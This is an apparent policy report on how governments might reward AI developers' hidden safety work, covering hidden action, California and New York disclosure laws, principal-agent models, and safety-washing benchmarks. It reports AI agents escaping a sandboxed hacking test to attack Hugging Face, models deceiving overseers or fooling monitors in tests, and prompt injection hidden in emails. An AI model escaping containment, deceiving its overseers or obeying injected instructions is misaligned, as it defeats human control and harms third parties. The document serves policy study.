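# Rewarding AI safety effort that regulators cannot directly observe

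## What regulators can and cannot see of AI safety work

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, and they put part of their money, staff and computing power into making those models less likely to cause harm. They test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, build software to monitor the model in use, guard it against theft, and sometimes hold back a release. The company bears the cost of this work, but much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers, so a company left to itself will probably do less of it than the public would want. A government can respond with prohibitions and fines, and it can also reward developers that do more. Rewarding them is difficult because the government cannot directly observe the work, a problem economists have long studied in other settings.

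*Safety effort* here means anything a developer does, at some sacrifice to itself, to make harm from its AI systems less likely or less severe. An *input measure* counts resources spent on that effort, such as money, staff or computing power. An *output measure* records what the effort produced, such as a test score, an audit finding or a rating. The *outcome* is the harm that does or does not occur. Such harm is often rare and often takes years to appear.

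Suppose a developer gives eight researchers six months to find out whether its new model deceives the people and programs that oversee it. They write a few hundred situations in which the model could gain by hiding something, test the model in them, read the transcripts and report to management. The input measure is eight salaries and a computing bill. The output measure might be the share of situations in which the model deceived its overseers, say 3%. The outcome is whether the model, two years later and with millions of users, hides something that leads to serious harm.

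Regulators cannot directly see the effort itself, which depends on how hard the researchers made the test situations, how long they kept looking after the first hundred showed no problems, and whether management was willing to lose six weeks of sales over a bad result. A team of eight researchers costs the same whether they want to find deception or just finish quickly. The careless team may even report a better score, since easy situations catch less deception.

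Some of what a company gives up for safety, such as time lost to postponed experiments, never appears in its budget or payroll. In August 2026 OpenAI said that tighter security around its training and testing had required engineering work and computing power and had delayed research. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported no figure for any of these.

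### Why the effort stays hidden

The most obvious obstacle for regulators is that safety work happens inside the company, where they cannot see it. Economists call this *hidden action* or moral hazard. Events in 2026 showed how little an outsider may learn. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued in November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, yet it learned of the attack from the victim. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few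 dozen external messages.

Those are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but the public radio station KQED had already described the same order of events in July. According to its *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. If the developer did not know what its agents were doing, a regulator who relies on the developer's reports could not have known either.

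Hidden action would matter less if results gave it away. A restaurant owner who never enters the kitchen can still taste the food. With AI catastrophes there is, most years, nothing to taste. California law counts as catastrophic a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Take two imaginary developers, a careful one with a 1% chance of such an incident each year and a careless one with a 2% chance. The careful developer gets through ten years without an incident with probability 0.99¹⁰, about 0.904. For the careless one the figure is 0.98¹⁰, about 0.817. A regulator who starts out thinking it equally likely that a given developer is careful or careless, and then watches ten quiet years, should now put the chance that it is careful at

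0.904 / (0.904 + 0.817) ≈ 0.53.

A decade of evidence has moved the regulator's estimate from 50% to 53%. Rarity and delay remove the easiest way to infer the hidden action, though they are not what makes it hidden.

The remaining obstacle is that safety work may also improve the product. A model that misleads its overseers may also tell a paying customer that broken code works, so fixing the problem helps sell subscriptions. The developer might therefore have funded the eight researchers anyway, and only the developer knows whether it would have. This is a case of *hidden information*, or adverse selection, which means the developer knows something about its costs or risks that the regulator does not. Rewarding work that the developer would have done anyway adds no safety. The overlap between safety and product work also makes room for safety-washing, where a company passes off capabilities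 work as safety work.

Secrecy also creates hidden information, since the developer has seen how its unreleased models behave and the regulator has not. But hidden action and hidden information need different remedies. A camera in every office would end the hidden action by letting the regulator see eight researchers working, but the regulator still would not know whether they would be there without the money.

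### What the law makes visible

In the United States, state law determines most of what a regulator is entitled to see. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules under the RAISE Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the statutory texts, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

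| Document | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, public | How the large developer "approaches" ten topics | How it "handles" the same ten topics, "in detail" |
| Model report, public, at release | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The same |
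| Summary of assessed risk from internal use, confidential | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the large developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts |
| Incident report, to the state | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Disclosure statement, to the state | None | Owners, addresses and contact persons of the large developer, renewed at least every two years |

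Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives in imminent danger. The ten framework topics include the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, protection against theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and legislatures then made the practice compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the modest bills, which mirrored what industry already did, became law while the most demanding ones failed. Regulators therefore see roughly what developers had already chosen to show.

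*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compared twelve frameworks. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection), and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, which separates a hard test from an easy one. Coverage of deception was even less consistent. Google DeepMind listed misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) among its risks, and xAI and Naver listed loss of control, while the versions from Anthropic and OpenAI that METR examined organised their tracked risks around weapons, hacking and automated AI research. The imaginary team of eight could therefore do excellent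 work that its employer's framework barely mentioned.

Developers also revise their frameworks, often without clearly disclosing what changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. Of the changes that altered what a commitment required, 64% did not appear clearly in the developer's own account of the revision. Counting vague mentions as disclosure lowers the figure to 30%. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and developers left weakenings unmentioned more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). A language model did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, with no second human coder, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but as Zhu points out, a justification explains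 why a document changed and need not list what changed.

### What the documents leave out

Neither law requires disclosure of safety spending, safety staffing or the computing power used for safety work. A state that wanted to reward these inputs would have to start collecting the figures.

Developers disclose the outputs of their safety work in summaries they write themselves, about tests they chose. The disclosure duty covers assessments made under each developer's own framework, and the law prescribes no common test, so two developers' results may not be comparable. Developers may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe the reason where they can and keep the full text for five years.

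Regulators can see least about the models a company uses internally. SB 53 requires summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't specify what facts they must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists useful facts to disclose: what share of the company's capacity for running models goes to internal ones, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how the models score on tests for misalignment, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool its monitors consistently. The last item covers nearly all of the deception team's work. Because competitors could infer a firm's research strategy from such facts, the paper suggests giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders rather than the public.

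Both laws define the critical incidents that developers must report narrowly. In outline, these are death or injury from stolen or tampered models or from loss of control, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. KQED reported that SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, partly because the attack began in a safety evaluation. The statute's exemption looks narrower than KQED's account, since it covers deception only in tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but the attack killed and injured nobody, so it did not meet the death or injury criterion.

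Under the exemption, a developer has no incident to report if its deception team finds that the model lies in 3% of the team's test situations. There is a good argument for this rule, since a developer that had to file a report each time a test found something would have a reason to test less. But it also means that the most informative evidence reaches the state only if the company puts it in a summary.

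Both laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbid materially false or misleading statements about them, except reasonable statements made in good faith. In New York a violation can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but only if someone detects it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law with a new model within weeks of the law taking effect, and that OpenAI disputed the charge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found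 few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and attributed this partly to scarce public information and a lack of standardised external audits.

Full compliance is not enough if a developer's framework is weak. ARI's later proposal for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, distinguishes checking that a company follows its framework from checking that the framework is good enough. It calls for the government to do both, by testing models and inspecting the company. Inspections are needed because model tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold while the developer did nothing, but only an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran the test.

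Defenders of the California approach would answer that it was meant as a start. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that regulating too early may lock in the wrong practices, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Since developers hold most of the expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later rules. This is a fair defence of a disclosure law, but a treasury still could not safely base payments on the disclosures. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) already sets out recommendations that go further, including state-written standards, wider incident reporting, and independent testing from training through to release, though these are not yet law.

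Governments can reward developers with money (a grant, tax credit or prize), faster approval, protection from some legal claims, public contracts, or public recognition, such as a published rating. Each reward has to depend on something an official can check. For the team of eight, the state could pay when it sees the payroll, when it receives the score, after an examiner has read the transcripts, or ten years later if nothing has gone wrong. The choice matters because a developer who knows the rule in advance will shape the work to fit it.

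## The economics of paying for work that is only partly measured

Economists developed most of the theory of rewarding hidden work between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, with repairmen, teachers and sales staff in mind. They call whoever pays the *principal* (here, the government) and whoever does the work the *agent* (here, an AI developer). The theory covers which measures a reward should depend on and how strongly, and the answers change a good deal once the agent has more than one task.

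### Which measures to use

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an agent who chooses how hard to work while the principal sees only a result that depends partly on luck. A fixed payment gives the agent no reason to work hard. Tying pay to the result provides that reason, but it also makes the pay of an agent who dislikes risk depend partly on luck. The best contract balances incentive against risk by varying pay according to how strongly each result suggests that the agent worked hard.

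Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. With his numbers, the repairman would supply one unit of effort under the best arrangement if the owner could watch the work, but only half a unit under the best contract when the owner sees only how long the machine ran. If the owner can also find out which part broke, the owner should pay more for the same running time when the repairman had no control over that part. Knowing which part broke is useful only because it makes the running time better evidence of effort.

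In general, an extra signal improves the contract exactly when it carries information about effort that the result does not already carry. Write x for the result, y for the signal and e for effort. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors,

f(x, y given e) = g(x, y) · h(x, e),

because effort then enters only through x. In every other case both sides can gain from using y, however noisy it is, so long as it costs nothing to collect and to write into the contract.

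Taken literally, this means a government should use anything even faintly related to safety effort, including the ten quiet years that moved the regulator's estimate from 50% to 53%. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, and real signals cost money. Holmström pointed out that the principal can save money by collecting the signal only after a bad result, or only at random. Random checks work well when each check is precise and the penalty can be large. A state examiner who read the deception team's transcripts one year in ten could give a developer that doesn't mind risk as much reason to be thorough as one who came every year, if ten times as much money depended on each visit. What economists call *limited liability* caps the penalty, because a company can lose only what it owns, or what the law allows.

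### How strongly to pay

The simplest contract is a straight line:

reward = a + b × measure.

Suppose the developer receives a fixed sum a plus b for each unit of the measure, which equals effort plus random noise with variance σ². Each unit of effort is worth 1 to society. Effort e costs the developer ½ce², so the cost of extra effort rises faster when c is high. Bearing the noise costs the developer another ½rb²σ², where r is how much the developer dislikes risk.

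The developer adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at e = b/c. The total gain to everyone is the value of the effort, minus its cost, minus the cost of the risk. Choosing b to make this total as large as possible gives

b = 1 / (1 + r·c·σ²).

The best strength, b, is 0.8 when r·c·σ² is 0.25, 0.5 when it is 1, and 0.2 when it is 4. The total gain at the best strength is b/(2c), compared with 1/(2c) when the principal can see the effort itself, so at b = 0.2 four fifths of the possible gain is lost.

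Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use this formula as their benchmark. They had shown earlier that a linear contract is best if the agent adjusts effort continuously and can watch the results build up. They think this set-up suits short periods, perhaps up to a year, in which steady effort accumulates. It therefore fits a quarterly test score much better than a rare catastrophe.

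Studies of contracts for executives, sharecroppers and franchisees mostly did not find the weaker incentive pay that the formula predicts in more uncertain settings, and some found the reverse. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, suggested that this is because employers in uncertain settings do not know what to tell workers to do, so they leave the decisions to the workers and pay by results. Governments are in much the same position with AI safety research, so a noisy measure is not by itself a good reason for a weak reward.

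A large company may also care little about risk. With no risk aversion (r = 0), the best incentive strength is 1, and society loses nothing by not seeing the effort. *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) derives this result for AI. In its model, the user gives the developer the whole benefit of a well-behaved system and keeps a fixed fee, so the developer has every reason to choose the right amount of effort. This works because everyone can observe the benefit. The benefit of safety effort is largely harm that did not happen, which nobody can measure and hand over to the developer.

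### When the measure differs from the goal

When a principal cannot measure the result it values, it has to base pay on a substitute measure. Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that such contracts generally provide less than ideal incentives, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Averaging over many observations reduces noise but does not correct a distorted measure.

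For example, suppose a developer meets subtle and obvious safety problems equally often, and can tell them apart while the regulator cannot. A unit of work on a subtle problem is worth 3 to society and raises the developer's test score by 1, while a unit on an obvious problem is worth 1 and raises the score by 3. Effort e on any problem costs ½e², and there is no noise. Ideally, the developer would put 3 units of work into each subtle problem and 1 into each obvious one. If it earns b per point of score, it instead puts b units into each subtle problem and 3b into each obvious one.

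The average gain per problem is 3b − 2.5b². It peaks at 0.9 when b = 0.6, compared with 2.5 under the ideal allocation. At b = 1 the gain is down to 0.5, and beyond b = 1.2 society would do better with no reward. The gain falls short of the ideal because the score responds most where the work matters least. An official who looked only at averages would miss this, since a unit of work is worth 2 on average and raises the score by 2 on average. If it raised the score by 3 on subtle problems and 1 on obvious ones, a reward of b = 1 would bring the full 2.5.

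### Two tasks, one of them measured

Holmström and Milgrom began with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test. One teacher in South Carolina had given her pupils answers to the statewide exam. The general problem arises when an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one of them.

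Let e1 be a developer's work on tests that the state scores, and e2 its search for dangers that no test yet covers. The developer's cost is

½(e1² + e2²) + 0.5·e1·e2.

Because of the last term, more of one kind of work makes the other more expensive, as happens when both need the same eight researchers. The developer has its own motives for safety, such as its reputation, its customers and its staff's convictions, and these are worth 1 to it per unit of either kind of work. The state adds b per unit of e1. The developer then stops adding work where

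e1 + 0.5·e2 = 1 + b and e2 + 0.5·e1 = 1.

For b between 0 and 1, the solution is e1 = (2 + 4b)/3 and e2 = (2 − 2b)/3. In the table's example, unmeasured work is worth three times as much to society as measured work, so total value is e1 + 3·e2.

| Reward b | Measured work e1 | Unmeasured work e2 | Total effort | Total value | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
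| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

As b rises from 0 to 1, the official in charge sees measured work triple. The developer's total effort rises by half, but its benefit to society falls by a quarter.

Raising b by one unit adds 4/3 to measured work and removes 2/3 from unmeasured work. Society therefore gains two units of measured work for each unit of unmeasured work it loses, and the reward does harm when unmeasured work is worth more than twice as much. Holmström and Milgrom's general condition for harm is

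B1 < B2 · C12/C22,

where B1 and B2 are the values of a little more measured and unmeasured work. C12 is how much a unit of one raises the cost of the next unit of the other, and C22 is how fast unmeasured work makes itself more expensive. In the example C12/C22 is 0.5. If it were 0.1, unmeasured work would have to be worth more than ten times as much before the reward did harm. If the two kinds of work helped each other, C12 would be negative and the reward would raise both. So a good deal turns on whether scored tests and open-ended searching compete for the same people and computers, which may differ from one company to another.

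The example also depends on the developer doing some unmeasured work voluntarily. If it had no motive of its own to do so, e2 would be zero from the start, and a reward for e1 would have nothing to displace. The more voluntary safety work someone thinks AI companies already do, the more reason they have to worry about this distortion.

Once b exceeds 1, the developer has no unmeasured work left to drop, and total value rises again. It returns to 2.67 when b reaches 1.67, but the work then costs the developer 3.56. This recovery assumes that measured work keeps its value without unmeasured work. Holmström and Milgrom assume the opposite about home renovation, where a job finished on time but without any care is worth nothing to the owner. The best contract then has no bonus for punctuality, even if the owner can measure it and the builder does not mind risk. A developer that passes every known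 test but never looks for new dangers could be similar to a builder who finishes on time but takes no care.

Besides paying less, a principal can restrict competing tasks so that they draw away less effort, or give the tasks to different agents, with strong incentives for the one whose work is easy to measure and a flat wage for the other. For example, a government could pay an outside laboratory for each standard test it runs and fund open-ended searching through fixed grants. Holmström and Milgrom cite evidence that firms behave this way. Electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned branches usually had no explicit bonus for profit or sales. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström described his career as a move away from a narrow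 focus on performance pay towards the non-financial instruments that firms use alongside it.

### Models of AI safety investment

Several researchers have since modelled the safety spending of AI companies directly, though they mostly leave out the problem of the unmeasured task.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a general developer that builds a model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. Each can add safety, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount added, and customers pay more for a safer product. In the paper's simplest case, with all costs and prices set to 1, suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.50, and makes a profit of about 0.19.

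Now the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The general developer knows the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, so it cuts its own contribution to zero. Its profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls almost to zero. Safety drops only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, but in this case any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that floor, so a lower floor can reduce safety by up to a quarter. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles from 0.50 to 1 and both companies earn 0.25, because the rule makes each do the extra work the other wanted.

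This backfiring resembles the two-task example because pressure in one place reduces effort in another, but here the effort moves between companies, and measurement isn't the cause. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single number that the regulator can see, and assume strict penalties for missing the floor. They warn about weak rules in the wrong place. A regulator that could not observe the number would also have to deal with companies that only appear to comply.

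The result also depends on how the model represents the industry. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling an AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents. Safety work means collecting data and training on it, and accidents become rarer as the data grow. In this model, minimum standards never reduce safety investment, whether they apply to the provider or the firms. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Very strict standards can still do damage by making firms give up the AI model or driving the provider out of the market.

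Tsoy also compares fines with subsidies. If the firms do some safety work themselves and the accident rate is inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, total safety work, including the provider's, is proportional to the square root of the ratio of accident costs to the price the firms pay for safety work. Doubling accident costs through fines or halving the price through subsidies would therefore increase total safety work by about 41%. Fines reduce the firms' profits, while subsidies increase them at taxpayers' expense.

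The effect of a subsidy on safety depends on who receives it. As long as the firms do some safety work of their own, they cut it when the provider does more, and total safety stays the same. A modest subsidy to the provider would then have no *additionality*, the term for the part of rewarded work that would not have happened without the reward. The subsidy raises safety if it goes to the firms, or if the provider already does so much that the firms do none.

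Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, in which officials can design audits properly and back them with large enough fines. The analysis covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice and excludes catastrophic risks. The modelled subsidy lowers the price of work that everyone recognises as safety work, but with a real subsidy, somebody has to decide which invoices qualify.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to modelling hidden effort. In its model, developers race to build an advanced system, and each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The government can make computing power cheaper, and it knows how productive each developer is and what each believes about risk. It cannot control how developers divide their computing power, because the same chips serve both purposes.

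In the model, a developer's performance is p = B·Xpᵝ and its safety is s = A·Xsᵅ·p^(−θ), where Xp and Xs are the computing power it gives to each. Safety is expressed as the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, and θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it grows more capable. Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies these odds by 2^(α−θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the odds fall by 29%, which would lower a 90% chance of avoiding disaster to about 86%. If developers are identical, cheaper computing reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

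A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the rivals then have no realistic chance of winning and the favoured developer can afford to spend on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, so there is no gain from building an even better system. Smaller subsidies are less reliable. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety, in some versions of the model because the rivals cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many settings, so they are not proven to hold in general.

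In this model, the government subsidises computing power, and the contract includes no measure of safety. The model is therefore a good argument against subsidising general inputs in the hope that some will go to safety. It does not show whether paying on a partial measure of safety would do better, which the two-task example addresses.

### Judgement, norms and combined measures

A principal can reduce the problem in several ways short of delaying payment until more is known or letting developers choose between contracts, such as by using judgement. An experienced examiner may be able to tell that a team looked hard for deception, even without being able to prove it in court. Holmström noted in 1979 that employers constantly use such unwritten information, and that concern for their reputation keeps them from abusing it.

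*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows when such promises are believable. Suppose a principal promises a bonus of 10 for work that only it can judge. Breaking the promise saves 10 today but ends a cooperation worth 2 a year more than the next best arrangement. At 10% interest, that 2 a year is worth 20 today, so the principal pays. Now suppose better objective measures, such as test scores, improve the next best arrangement, so that the cooperation is worth only 0.8 a year more. That is worth 8 today, less than the 10 saved by breaking the promise, so the promise is no longer believable. Better objective measures can therefore destroy the trust that bonuses based on judgement depend on. The paper also shows that, in other circumstances, better measures make the cooperation more valuable and so strengthen the promise.

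This reply is probably weaker for governments than for firms. A firm that cheats its staff has trouble hiring, whereas the official who promised a developer favourable treatment may be out of office after the next election. Discretion also gives developers a reason to lobby the official who exercises it.

Professional norms are another answer, since engineers and scientists often do careful work that nobody checks. In the two-task example, a norm protects against the distortion if it sets a minimum standard for unmeasured work, but not if it only makes researchers care more about that work. Suppose researchers do care more, raising the developer's own motive for unmeasured work from 1 to 2 per unit. With no reward, total value is 6, far above the earlier 2.67, but a reward of b = 0.5 for measured work still lowers total value by a third of a unit, as before. If researchers instead keep their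 original motives but refuse to let unmeasured work fall below 0.67, a reward of b = 1 raises measured work to 1.67 and total value from 2.67 to 3.67.

The government can also combine imperfect measures. Suppose an examiner grades how thoroughly the team searched for new dangers, and the grade is noisy but right on average. The government pays 0.5 per unit of measured work and 0.25 per unit of the examiner's grade. A developer that does not mind risk keeps unmeasured work at 0.67 and raises measured work to 1.17, for a total value of 3.17, compared with 2.33 under the test-score reward alone. The total is higher because the examiner's grade responds to work that the test score misses. If the government spent the extra 0.25 on a second score from the same kind of test, the total would fall to 2.17.

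## Telling safety work from capabilities work

To reward safety effort, someone has to decide which work counts as safety work. This is hard in AI because the same work often makes a model both safer and more capable (better at tasks in general).

### Work that does both

The best-known case is training on human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and game-playing programs. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate program learned to predict their choices, and the robot or game-playing program then practised until it scored well on those predictions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The paper gives both a safety motive, the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values,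 and a practical one, the wish to use machine learning on tasks whose goals are hard to write down.

OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to the language model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. On tasks where answers should draw only on a supplied text, the share containing made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Training the largest model this way took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The team concluded that, at least for its customers' tasks, such work was a better investment than training bigger models. The new models also complied more with users who had bad intentions, and when told to be toxic they were much more toxic than GPT-3.

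ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Paul Christiano, who had led the alignment work at OpenAI for a time, debated with a critic how much that work had contributed to ChatGPT's success, in the comments on the 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic thought human feedback was almost the only thing that set ChatGPT apart from GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano gave more weight to the convenient chat format and thought that training on good sample dialogues would have worked about as well. They never agreed, and an official with less inside knowledge would probably be no better able to judge how much credit the feedback training deserved.

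A current example is protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, such as an order to forward the user's files. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares agent-safety benchmarks (standard tests for ranking models), including one for prompt injection. The 18 models tested resisted between 31% and 94% of attacks. Protecting against these attacks is safety work, but any business that lets an agent read its email has a reason to pay for it.

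### Safety-washing

The overlap between safety and capabilities work lets companies claim credit for safety work they have not done. In *Safetywashing*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Scholl (2022) adapted the term from "greenwashing", a company's misleading display of care for the environment. One of Scholl's examples was a start-up that planned to teach models to use every software interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence. The term may be older, since one reader recalled hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. By 2023, people on the forum were also using it for companies that exaggerate how much they care about safety, for instance by publicising a safety team with little power.

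*Safety-washing* therefore has two meanings. One is overstating how safe a company or its products are. If California is right that OpenAI promised strict control over tests it did not control, that would be an example. An inspector can catch this by comparing what the company says with what it does.

The other meaning is counting capabilities work as safety work, as the start-up arguably did. Everything the company says about such work may be true, and its staff may sincerely believe it makes AI safer. An inspector can confirm that the work took place without showing that it belongs in the rewarded category.

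*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which shares its title with Scholl's essay, describes three ways this happens. People assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is safety research. Companies report flattering scores to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. Researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. A government reward would strengthen the financial motive and tempt companies to relabel existing spending as safety work.

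One proposed remedy was a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of catastrophe and whether it also advances capabilities. A sceptic replied that a researcher can argue that almost any AI paper reduces risk, and pointed to a forecasting paper that said better forecasts would help political leaders. Supporters answered that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge. That may be enough for a scientific debate, but a treasury would still have to decide which side was right.

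### The first large measurement

Ren and colleagues measured whether models that are more capable in general also score better on safety benchmarks. If they do, a developer can raise its safety score just by training a bigger model.

They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and 26 chat models. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units. A model's capabilities score is then a weighted sum,

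score = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + w12·z12,

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark. The weights are those that spread the models out as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, this single number captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. It ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

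Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and computed the correlation between the rankings. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6·(sum of d²) / (n·(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1.

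For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. The table gives their results for chat models.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answers match what people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.787 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.621 |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 0.822 |
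| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Hard questions, used to study how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do | GPQA | 0.777 |
| | QuALITY | 0.888 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | ANLI | 0.815 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.655 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 0.458 |
| Stating the right degree of confidence (compared with accuracy on one benchmark) | Brier score | 0.955 |
| | RMS calibration error | 0.201 |
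| Social bias | BBQ, clear questions | 0.768 |
| | Winogender | 0.756 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.332 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.285 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.373 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite tricks ("jailbreaks") | GCG | −0.284 |
| | Human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 |
| | TAP | −0.428 |
| Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
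| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP, chemical | −0.811 |
| | WMDP, cyber | −0.860 |
| | WMDP, biological | −0.875 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Most of these scores also correlated with the computing power used in training. For TruthfulQA, that correlation was 0.831.

A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to its correlation with capabilities. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both measure resistance to deliberate trickery, yet their correlations have opposite signs. The choice of formula matters too, as with the two measures of confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero, because its confidence matches its accuracy. So does a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. But the Brier score, where lower is better, adds a term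 p(1 − p) for accuracy p. It therefore rewards the model that knows more, giving the first 0.09 and the second 0.24.

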